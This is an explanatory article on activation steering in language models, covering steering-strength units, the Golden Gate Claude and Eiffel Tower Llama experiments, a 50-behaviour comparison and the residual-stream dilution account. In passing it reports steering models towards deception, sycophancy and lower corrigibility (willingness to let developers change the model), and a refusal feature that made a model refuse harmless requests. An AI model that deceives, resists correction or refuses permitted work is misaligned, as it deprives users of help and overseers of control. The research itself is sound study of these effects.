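# Why activation steering often needs large amplification, and what limits its reliability

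## How activation steering works and how its strength is measured

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, the user adds a chosen vector to its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and the model continues its computation from the altered numbers. For instance, a vector built from the contrast between angry and calm text can make the model's continuation angrier. The model's weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the user stops adding the vector.

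Choosing how much of the steering vector to add is difficult. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, report that the intended behaviour does not appear if too little is added, and that the output degrades beyond repair if too much is. Published settings range from 1 or 2 to 10 or more. Whether a tenfold amplification is large depends on the activations the vector is added to and the unit in which its strength is measured.

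### The residual stream, logits and the softmax

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a passage, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the outcome back to it:

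h(next layer) = h + layer contribution

The running vector h at each token position is called the residual stream. It has 1,600 coordinates in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many early steering experiments. Each layer only adds to the stream, so a vector added at layer 6 is still part of the sum at the last layer unless a layer in between adds its negative.

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier token positions, and the feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately. In most current models, each sublayer first normalizes its input by rescaling a copy of the residual stream to a standard length, which leaves the stream itself unchanged. Some versions also subtract the average of the coordinates, and most multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. Because of this normalization, the next sublayer computes nearly the same thing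 if the stream doubles in length, but something different if the stream changes direction. Adding a vector of length 50 turns a stream of length 100 considerably but barely turns one of length 1,000.

After the last layer the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by a matrix W, which yields one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

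p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If there are just two tokens, with logits 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. Raising the lower logit by 1 changes them to 73% and 27%, raising it by 2 makes them equal, and raising it by 4 changes them to 12% and 88%.

### Adding the vector

The steering formula is short:

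h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is the number that multiplies it. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. In the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse, the steered stream goes straight into the last step, so the logits become W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv, and each logit changes linearly with α. This need not hold in a full transformer, because the vector usually enters partway through the network and every later layer responds to the changed stream. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, a user can apply one fixed vector in many contexts, but its effect on the output depends on the state it is added to and the computation that follows.

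The user also has to choose a layer. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, tried a vector for weddings at each layer of GPT-2-XL. It worked at the first layer, was most effective at layer 6 and became less effective after that. At layer 6, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. A more abstract vector, for conspiracy theories, worked better at layer 23. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tested every layer of two of Meta's chat models. They found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

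The choice of token positions also matters, and it varies more between studies. Turner and colleagues added their vector at the opening positions of the prompt, so it could affect later tokens only through attention. They found that later positions gave stronger steering, though changing the very last one reliably broke the syntax. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the user's prompt, so it also acts directly on each token the model writes. *Steering Awareness* (2025), a study of whether models can detect steering, used only the final token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. An α of 2 at one position is a much smaller intervention than an α of 2 at all of them, but the usual formula doesn't show the difference. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) includes positions in its notation, with one index for where the researcher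 extracts the vector and another for where it is added.

### Vectors from contrasting texts

The commonest recipe for v is a subtraction. The researcher runs the model on texts that show a behaviour and on texts that do not, records the residual stream at a fixed layer, and takes the difference between the two averages:

v = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it

Panickssery and colleagues call their version contrastive activation addition. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and the other with the letter that does not. They take the difference between the two texts' activations at the answer letter and average it over hundreds of pairs. Most of the question's content cancels because it is the same in both texts. Anything else that consistently differs between the texts stays in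 the vector along with the behaviour.

On 50 held-out questions per behaviour, the method moved most scores in the intended direction. For example, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. Corrigibility here means willingness to let developers change the model. But for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, adding the vector lowered the score slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

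The subtraction matters even with a single pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues gave GPT-2-XL the prompt "I hate you because" and added the difference between its activations for "Love" and "Hate". The model continued with an affectionate sentence. When they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt instead of those for "Hate", the continuation was as hostile as it was without steering.

The idea of moving along a direction in a network's internal space predates activation steering. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed in 2013 that arithmetic on word vectors could solve some analogies, and by 2016 computer vision researchers were adding a "smile" direction to generated faces. For language models, Turner and colleagues cite the Plug-and-Play Language Model of Dathathri and colleagues (2020) as an early antecedent. It used a separate classifier to nudge activations towards a chosen attribute.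 Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors in 2022, but had to run gradient descent for each one. In August 2023, Turner and colleagues avoided that step by subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a related method for truthfulness the same year, and contrastive activation addition followed in December.

These methods assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, and more of the concept as a larger component along that direction. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Successful steering is some evidence for the hypothesis, but it does not establish the mechanism. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write that it is still unclear precisely why such methods work.

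### Vectors from sparse autoencoders

A second source of directions needs no contrasting texts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a language model. Its encoder converts an activation vector x into a very long list of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds an approximation of x from that list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

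Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, each fᵢ measures how active that direction is on the current token, and b is a constant vector. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and feature activity, so the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from few directions. Researchers then label each feature based on the texts where it is most active.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The error term is the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

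With a feature in hand, the user can treat its direction as v and add αdᵢ everywhere. The alternative is clamping, which Templeton and colleagues used. They split the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the error term, replaced the activity of one feature by a chosen value c, left the error term alone, and let the later layers continue from the new sum, at every token position. If dᵢ has length 1, this comes to

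h ← h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's own activity at that position. Clamping is thus an addition whose size varies with the input. Where the feature is silent, it adds the full c. Where the feature is already active at 5 and the target is 50, it adds 45, while plain addition would push by 50 in both places.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, a 2024 paper on making models refuse or comply, argues that contrastive activation addition applies a fixed push regardless of how much of the behaviour the context has already produced, so the same α can result in different levels of the behaviour. Clamping removes that variation for one feature, but not for features with related meanings, which may be high or low on any given token.

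### Three units for one push

The simplest way to report strength is the raw multiplier, α in the formula. Panickssery and colleagues used values of 1 and 2 in either direction, and Turner and colleagues mostly searched between 3 and 20. These ranges cannot be compared directly, because the size of the push also depends on the length of the vector that α multiplies. *Steering Awareness* deliberately leaves its vectors at the length the subtraction produces, which depends on the data, so two concepts steered at α = 4 in the same model may receive pushes of quite different sizes. When that study compares ways of extracting vectors, it first rescales them all to a common length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* similarly matches the length of its random control vectors to that of the real one. If v has length 1, α is the length of the push.

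Work on SAEs often measures steering strength instead in multiples of a feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data. When Templeton and colleagues clamp a feature to 10, they set it to ten times that maximum. Most of their experiments use values between −10 and 10. Clamping a feature for code errors to 3 made the model report an error in a correct program. For their Golden Gate Bridge example, they clamped the feature behind Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* demonstration to 10. At around ±100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

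They also report that interesting results typically required values above the feature's maximum activation on its training data. Measuring strength in multiples of that maximum shows how unusual a value is for that feature, but a feature that activates rarely and weakly can exceed its maximum many times over without moving the residual stream very far.

Relative strength measures exactly that movement. It is the length of the added vector divided by the length of the residual stream where it enters:

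relative strength = ‖αv‖ / ‖h‖

Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and a feature's highest natural activation is 5. Clamping the feature from inactive to ten times its maximum adds a vector of length 10 × 5 = 50, so the relative strength is 50 / 100 = 0.5. An intervention that is large relative to the feature's maximum can therefore be moderate relative to the stream. The table gives more invented cases for the same stream, with feature directions of length 1 and features that are inactive before the intervention.

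| Vector | Setting | Length of push | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature with maximum 5 | 1 × maximum | 5 | 0.05 |
| Feature with maximum 5 | 10 × maximum | 50 | 0.5 |
| Feature with maximum 5 | 100 × maximum | 500 | 5 |
| Feature with maximum 40 | 10 × maximum | 400 | 4 |
| Difference-of-means vector of length 20 | α = 2 | 40 | 0.4 |

Relative strength matters in practice because of normalization. If the steering vector is at right angles to the residual stream, a relative strength of 0.5 lengthens the stream from 100 to about 112. The next sublayer then scales its copy back to the usual length, which shrinks the original content to 89% of its former size. At a relative strength of 10, the original content shrinks to about 10%.

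Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL at that level. They calculated that their vector for anger minus calm, which was effective at α = 10, was nearly ten times as long as the residual stream they added it to. By their rough estimate, the vector then determined around 90% of the normalized stream. They added it only at the opening positions of the prompt, which may partly explain why the text stayed coherent. Relative strength, like the other two units, doesn't account for how many positions the vector is added to. It also depends on the layer, since the residual stream tends to grow longer with depth.

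Papers do not always report the numbers needed to convert their steering strengths to a common scale. Templeton and colleagues scaled Claude's activations so that their average squared length equals the number of coordinates in the residual stream. With 10,000 coordinates, a typical length would be 100. Anthropic did not disclose the model's size, so an outside reader cannot calculate how strong the Golden Gate setting of 10 was relative to the model's typical activations.

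These units measure how strongly an experiment steered the model. Two questions remain. The first is why weak steering along a direction that demonstrably represents the concept so often has no visible effect. The second is why strong steering is so unreliable, working on one input, failing on the next, and ruining the text at a slightly higher strength.

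## What happens to the output as steering gets stronger

Steering is usable at intermediate strengths, where the model shows the intended behaviour and the text stays mostly readable. Weaker steering has no noticeable effect, and stronger steering ruins the text. The usable range is often narrow, and the strengths it covers vary with the input and the behaviour.

### The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration

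The best-known success dates from May 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was clamped to 10. The feature had been inactive in that conversation, so the steering alone introduced the topic. Anthropic then opened the steered model to the public for 24 hours as Golden Gate Claude. It recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when a user asked how to spend $10, and its response to a request for a love story was about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

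Other features changed Claude's answers at lower settings. With a feature for addition clamped to 5, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and described the function as computing a sum. With a feature for AI assistants clamped to −2, it introduced itself as a person. These individual examples don't establish a failure rate.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported a more systematic test in October 2024. Researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features, most of them related to social bias or political views, at nine settings between −20 and 20. They measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Accuracy stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that all 29 features shared this range. Accuracy on PubMedQA,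 a set of biomedical questions, followed a similar pattern. Nine settings across so wide a span give only a rough estimate of where the sharp drop begins, and the researchers sampled just ten answers per question, which added noise.

The range shows only how far a user can steer before accuracy suffers. A feature may still have no visible effect within it. If both publications measure strength in multiples of the feature's maximum activation, the Golden Gate setting of 10 lies outside the range, and a model can apparently hold a conversation about the bridge at a strength that would lower its exam scores.

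In one example from the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, Durmus et al. (2024) asked Claude to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question, and varied the strength of a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering strength of 5, it used "she" and added a comment on nursing as a historically female profession. At 12, it stayed on the steered topic but no longer completed the sentence, and talked about women in elementary teaching instead.

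Steering also changed traits that the researchers had not targeted. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias, by 10%, and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration changed it by only 3.9%. These changes all occurred at steering strengths where exam accuracy held up, so a normal MMLU score does not show that steering changed only the targeted trait.

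Some of this spillover may come from associations the model learned in training between different opinions. When Durmus et al. used written instructions instead of steering, the model gave 16.3% anti-immigration answers when told to generally support abortion rights and 51.45% when told to generally oppose abortion. Stronger instructions did not always have stronger effects either. The "generally anti-abortion" prompt produced 83% anti-abortion answers, but the "strongly anti-abortion" prompt produced only 68%.

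Steering with a feature for presenting multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine categories of the BBQ test. At a setting of 5, it lowered the age bias score by 17% without reducing test accuracy.

### A replication with the Eiffel Tower

Outside researchers cannot repeat the Claude experiment directly because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to build an equivalent with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. The project used a published SAE and chose a layer 15 feature, number 21576, that activates on mentions of the Eiffel Tower. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

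Manual trials already showed a narrow margin between steering too weakly and too strongly. On the prompt "Who are you?", a coefficient of 8 made the model pretend to be a large metal structure, and 11 produced repetitive gibberish. On a request for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 led to a clear mention of the tower. The table converts these coefficients into the other two units, assuming a feature direction of length 1. The project found that activation length at each layer roughly equals the layer's number, so the typical length here is about 15.

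| Coefficient | Multiple of the feature's maximum | Relative strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7 | 0.53 | Worked on "Who are you?", no obvious effect on the business prompt |
| 11 | 2.3 | 0.73 | Gibberish on "Who are you?", worked on the business prompt |
| Above 20 | Above 4.2 | Above 1.3 | Almost always gibberish |
| 47.7 | 10 | 3.2 | The Golden Gate multiple, far inside the gibberish range |

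The project then tested a grid of strengths with 50 prompts. Using a scheme borrowed from the steering benchmark AxBench, a judge model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for referring to the tower, following the instruction and being fluent. At low strengths, the grades matched the unsteered model's, with a zero for the tower. At around half the typical length of the layer's activations, references to the tower increased, but fluency and instruction following dropped rather abruptly. At still higher strengths, the references disappeared and the model produced strings such as "E E E E E".

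The best relative strength was therefore about 0.5, or about twice the feature's maximum. This can be consistent with Anthropic's tenfold setting, because the size of the maximum relative to the residual stream varies between features.

For the Eiffel Tower feature, the ratio of the maximum to the stream's length is 4.77 / 15, or about 0.32, so a multiple of about 1.6 gives a relative strength of 0.5. A feature with a ratio of 0.05, like the first invented case in the earlier table, needs a multiple of 10 to reach the same strength.

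Anthropic has not published the ratio for the Golden Gate feature, but a rough calculation suggests it is on the order of 0.05. If 300 active features at right angles to one another equally shared the 65% of the variance that Claude's SAEs account for, each would have a length of √(0.65 / 300), or about 0.05 of the stream's length. This estimate is for an average active feature, and a feature's maximum will be higher, so the Golden Gate push may well have exceeded 0.5.

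*Scaling Monosemanticity* also warns that its training method systematically underestimates the strength of active features. If the recorded maximum is too low, "ten times the maximum" is less extreme than it sounds. Other differences may also matter, such as Claude's larger size or an unusually suitable feature. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* raises both possibilities but doesn't resolve either.

Better tuning helped somewhat. Clamping the feature produced more references to the tower than adding a fixed amount did, and the text was just as fluent. The project also made sampling less random and penalized tokens the model had already used, which reduced repetition.

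It then used Bayesian optimization to search for good strengths for eight Eiffel Tower features at once, spread over four layers. This method fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next settings to try. The gain over a single feature was marginal. The features may duplicate one another, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were so noisy.

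### Fifty behaviours in one model

A landmark is easy to recognize, and one feature in one model is weak evidence about steering in general. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours of five types: personality traits, misalignment behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, social personas such as a pirate or a vegan, public figures such as Marie Curie, and styles such as capitalization. They revised the paper in January 2026 under the title *What Can We Actually Steer?*. The new abstract repeats the main findings, but the new title no longer contrasts traits with facts.

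For each behaviour, Bas and Novak computed a difference-of-means vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that encouraged its opposite or neutral behaviour, each combined with 20 questions. They varied α from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers from 0 to 100.

Scores for the intended trait rose at small values of α, peaked at low to moderate values and then declined, although a minority of behaviours, mostly formatting and style, continued to benefit from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout and approached zero at the largest values. The weak effect at small α is less visible here than in the Eiffel Tower experiment, possibly because α = 1 was already substantial steering.

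The paper compares steering with simply telling the same model to adopt the behaviour. These are the average trait scores:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social personas | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering for style had mixed results. It worked for double spacing but often scored below prompting for capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that a steering vector can shift a model's general disposition but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie.

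The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. Bas and Novak write in their analysis of steering strength that personas and style reached the highest peak scores and that personality and misalignment peaked lower, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 90.8 for personality. Public figures do worst in both analyses. Bas and Novak also tested only one layer, and they acknowledge that other behaviours might respond better at other depths.

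Steering increased the hallucination score by more than 60 points relative to prompting, which Bas and Novak interpret as a sign that the model can easily start hallucinating. This result also needs caution because strong steering makes answers incoherent, and a judge model may count some of that incoherence as hallucination.

Larger training sets allowed stronger steering. Vectors from few examples peaked at low values of α, while vectors from many examples kept improving at higher values and broke down later. Bas and Novak suggest that about ten examples capture the direction and that a hundred or more remove noise from it. Their plotted evidence covers only the vegan persona.

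Part of the effect may come from measuring α in multiples of the vector's length. Bas and Novak report that the raw difference between the two sets of activations shrank as they added examples, so the same α multiplied a shorter vector and gave a smaller push. That would explain why α could be set higher with larger training sets, but not why steering quality also improved.

The separation between positive and negative examples was almost uncorrelated with steering success (r = −0.045), so it was of little use for predicting which behaviours would respond. The paper describes this separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear whether the result rules out a role for vector length.

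### What strong steering damages

Steering degrades the output even at its best setting. In a fuller test of the Eiffel Tower feature on 400 prompts, the project compared a model steered at the best strength from its first search with an unsteered model instructed to mention the tower in every answer. The steered model averaged 0.78 out of 2 for fluency, against 1.55 for the instructed one. About 27% of the steered model's three-word sequences were repeats, above the project's 20% threshold for a problem in a short answer.

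The steered model's average grades were moderate, at 1.03 for mentioning the tower and 1.35 for following instructions, but its answers were rarely good in every respect. The project also computed the harmonic mean of each answer's three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero and at least 1 otherwise. This averaged 0.44 for the steered model and 1.67 for the instructed one, so at most 44% of the steered answers had no zero among their three grades.

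The 50-behaviour study found losses of similar size. Average coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering, compared with about 88 with prompting. Relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These figures average over all steering trials, so they probably overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tests an automatic method that steers several features at once, and it also identifies lost coherence as the main obstacle to competing with prompts.

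Steering can damage a model even when its text stays fluent. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an attempt to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests by clamping a refusal feature. The steered model also refused more harmless requests and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. Checking only whether the model refuses harmful requests would miss these losses.

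A steering setting that works in one experiment may not work in the next. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced Anthropic's style of feature steering on an open model and found the results fragile, with success depending on the layer, the strength and the context.

### What an explanation must account for

The weak effect at low steering strengths is puzzling because even a push 1.7 times as large as the feature's highest recorded activation had no obvious effect on the business prompt. To explain this, we need to know what happens to such a push between layer 15 and the output, or why a real change in the output probabilities doesn't show in the text.

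An explanation also has to account for the narrow usable range. For the prompt "Who are you?", raising the coefficient from 8 to 11, an increase of less than 40%, turned a convincing impersonation into gibberish. If the model's response grew in proportion to the coefficient, the text should have changed more gradually.

The collapse also affects the target behaviour. References to the Eiffel Tower disappeared at high strengths, and most trait scores in the 50-behaviour study declined. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for a simplified model that strong steering raises prediction error, but a full explanation of the collapse must also cover the loss of the target behaviour.

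The variation is the hardest result to explain by steering strength alone. The two Eiffel Tower prompts received the same vector at the same layer, but the coefficient that worked on one failed on the other. Formatting behaviours improved at strengths where most others were already declining, and on some inputs steering moves the behaviour in the wrong direction. The effect must therefore also depend on the vector's direction and on the model's activations at the point where the vector is added.

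## The view that the added vector is diluted

The simplest explanation for why weak steering does so little is that the residual stream outgrows the added vector. The vector keeps its length through the network, but every layer adds more to the stream. Since each sublayer takes a normalized copy of the stream as input, the vector makes up a shrinking share of the input to later sublayers. The user has to add a much larger vector at the start for it to still make up a noticeable share in the last layers.

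### How fast the residual stream grows

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the length of the residual stream in GPT-2-XL and several other models. In GPT-2-XL, it grew at a nearly constant rate of about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41 of 48. Much of this growth seems to come from the weights. When they fed random inputs of a standard size into the feed-forward sublayers, the outputs between layers 30 and 43 grew with depth at the same rate. They favour the explanation that normalization makes it easier for a layer to write slightly larger new content than to erase old content, because erasing it would require writing its exact negative without access to the stream's true length.

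The stream grows in part simply because each layer adds a vector to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives this growth by assuming that every layer's contribution is an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths then add up, so the stream has length √L after L layers, and its length would double between layer 8 and layer 32.

In real models, the length of the activations can grow much faster than that. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports growth by orders of magnitude across 16 models from nine families. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), a study of which SAE features can steer a model, reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 of a 2-billion-parameter model and about 188 two layers later.

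The stream does not always grow, however. Heimersheim and Turner found that it got shorter in the later layers of some EleutherAI models. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) compared activations from real text with artificial ones that had similar statistics. The real activations grew moderately from layer to layer, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. A growth rate measured on ordinary text may therefore not hold for a steered stream.

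### A worked example

Suppose the stream has length 100 and the user adds a vector of length 50 at right angles to it, a relative strength of 0.5. This turns the stream by arctan(0.5), or about 27°. If the unsteered stream grows by 4.5% per layer, its length after 24 layers is 100 × 1.045²⁴, or about 288. The added vector still has length 50, so its relative strength falls to 50 / 288, or about 0.17, and the angle falls to about 10°. The table repeats the calculation for other strengths.

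| Relative strength when added | Angle when added | Relative strength after 24 layers | Angle after 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.03 | 2° |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.17 | 10° |
| 1 | 45° | 0.35 | 19° |
| 2 | 63° | 0.70 | 35° |
| 10 | 84° | 3.5 | 74° |

To keep a relative strength of 0.5 after 24 layers, the user would have to add a vector of length 144, which turns the stream by 55° at the injection point. Dilution could therefore also explain why the usable range is narrow. The layers just after the injection receive the vector at almost full strength, so a vector large enough to matter at the end may disrupt them.

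The example assumes that later layers do not react to the vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues include the reaction by writing the final stream as

h + αv + R(α)

where h is now the unsteered final stream and R(α) is everything the later layers write differently because of the steering. They prove that R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, because the sublayers read normalized inputs. The term αv has no such bound, so it eventually dominates, and the logits approach those of the steering vector alone, whatever the prompt was. Enough amplification therefore always overcomes dilution, but at the cost of the model's response to the prompt.

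The amplification needed to offset dilution depends on the model and the layer. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the stream's length roughly equalled the layer number, so it about doubled between layer 15, where the vector was added, and layer 32. A vector with a relative strength of 0.5 when added would still have a relative strength of about 0.23 at layer 32. Dilution in that model therefore accounts for about a factor of two, a modest part of the amplification users often need.

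### Equal relative strength at different layers and in different models

If dilution is the main reason why the necessary α varies, measuring strength relative to the stream should bring the response curves from different layers and models closer together. The usual way to do this is a norm-based calibration. The researcher runs the model on ordinary text, records the average length r of the stream at each layer, and sets

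α = ρ × r / ‖v‖

where ρ is the desired relative strength. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses this conversion to compare four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of the stream at each individual token instead of an average, and tries values of ρ from 0 to 1.

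The calibration predicts damage quite well. Across 56 steering settings in the four models, Raj found a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and the loss of accuracy in predicting Wikipedia text.

Scaling the vector to the length of the stream does much less to equalize its effect on behaviour. Raj also added vectors for seven behaviours at a relative strength of 0.20 at seven depths, and measured how far each one moved the scores for the other six behaviours. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% of the model's depth, but only 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. If dilution were the only factor, the effect should have grown steadily with depth, because a vector added later passes through fewer layers. The test is indirect because it measures side effects on behaviours other than the intended one, but the peak in the middle suggests that the layers differ in more than the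 length of the stream.

*Look Before You Steer* found that steering could be too strong in one model and too weak in another. The study scaled its steering coefficients by the length of the stream, so the vectors added at layer 24 of the smaller model were about 2.5 times as long as those at layer 22, and the output became incoherent. Dilution can explain this, because a vector added at layer 22 loses about 60% of its relative strength by layer 24, while one added at layer 24 is still at full strength there. But at layer 36 of a 9-billion-parameter model, 86% of the way through, most features needed larger coefficients than any the study tried.

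Comparisons between models are similarly mixed. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. Their unscaled difference-of-means vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 of the stream's length, so the same α could be more than twice as strong in one model as in another. With these vectors, steering appeared to work better in larger models. This trend disappeared when they calibrated the strength, but also when they corrected only their measure of the effect, so the uncalibrated strength was not the sole cause.

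Calibration alone did not make the models comparable either. When they steered every model at a relative strength of 1, two-thirds of the way through its layers, the share of concepts that passed their test was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, from the smallest model to the largest. They then chose the layer and strength for each model on separate concepts and tested a larger set, and the rates were much more even, between 0.71 and 1.00. Raj also concludes that relative strength does not remove the need to tune each model separately.

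### Angle and length

Normalization makes the stream's direction matter more than its length to the next sublayer, so it helps to describe a steering intervention by two numbers: the angle between the steered stream and the steering vector, and the steered stream's length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

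They first trained simple classifiers to recognize each concept from the activations. Classifiers given only the activation's direction did about as well as those given the whole vector, while those given only its length were close to chance.

Aparin and Gaintseva then steered the models so that the stream at every token reached the same cosine with the steering vector. If the stream starts at right angles to the vector, reaching a cosine of 0.7 takes a relative strength of 0.98 and makes the stream 40% longer. One method kept the extra length, and another scaled the stream back to its original length. Both produced the same angle, but at high strengths the rescaled version damaged fluency and MMLU accuracy far more.

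They also ran a test that held the cosine at 0.7 and varied only the length. Making the stream 20% longer than the original reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the intended behaviour changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer residual stream vector leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. Normalization points to a different explanation, because it means that length matters only by changing the effect of later additions. If the vector is 20% longer, the same layer contributions change its direction less. Dilution then helps steering, because it weakens the effect of whatever the later layers add in response to an unusual input.

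This experiment supports the premise that angle matters more than length for the intended behaviour. It does not test whether dilution explains the need for strong steering, because all the interventions were at one layer, about three-quarters of the way through each model.

### Adding the vector at several layers

A user can also counteract dilution by adding the vector again at later layers. Under the assumptions of the worked example, adding it at a relative strength of 0.011 at each of 25 layers would leave the same final share, 0.17, as adding it once, at a strength of 0.5, at the first of those layers.

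Needing a smaller push at each layer is only weak evidence of dilution, because repeated pushes add up even in a stream that doesn't grow. Without growth, 25 pushes of 0.02 would match one of 0.5. An experiment would have to distinguish 0.011 from 0.02 to show that dilution made the difference, but the available comparisons measure the overall success of multi-layer steering.

Whether steering at every layer works better than steering at one depends on the model. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives steering vectors from changes to a model's weights, compared the two. With steering at every layer, the average score for following the intended behaviour rose from 64.7% to 81.2% in a Qwen model and from 32.0% to 34.3% in a Gemma model, but fell from 42.5% to 35.4% in a Mistral model. If dilution were the main obstacle, all three should have improved, unless the combined steering was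 too strong for Mistral.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) coordinates SAE-based steering across several layers. On harmless prompts, it raised perplexity several times less than contrastive activation addition at one layer. But applying contrastive activation addition at several layers was no easier to control than applying it at one, and small changes in the coefficient still caused large changes in quality. *CircuitSteer* attributes part of its gain on an easier task, but not its overall advantage, to the number of layers.

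*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports a related result for a method that amplifies the keys that attention sublayers use to select earlier tokens, instead of adding a vector. Almost all of the effect on the model's activations appeared as soon as the amplification was raised, whereas including more layers changed the activations gradually. The number of layers may therefore be a better control than the strength at each layer, but this is poor evidence about dilution because the method works differently.

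### Dilution of the model's own features

The main objection to this explanation is that the same growth also dilutes what the model's own layers add to the stream. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that later layers must add larger and larger vectors to change the stream's direction meaningfully. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of the layer contributions relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers. Researchers who design new architectures call this weakening "Pre-LN dilution" or the "Curse of Depth", according to *DepthBench* (2026).

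Yet models respond to natural differences that are small compared with the stream. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for emotions in a model that handles images and text. The vectors had lengths of 33 to 59 in a stream of about 244 to 391, so the natural difference was roughly a seventh of the stream's length. The Eiffel Tower feature's recorded maximum was 0.32 of the stream's length, yet an added vector of 0.53 of the stream's length had no obvious effect on the business prompt. Growth in the stream after layer 15 would shrink both by the same factor relative to the stream, so it cannot explain why the larger, added vector had so little effect.

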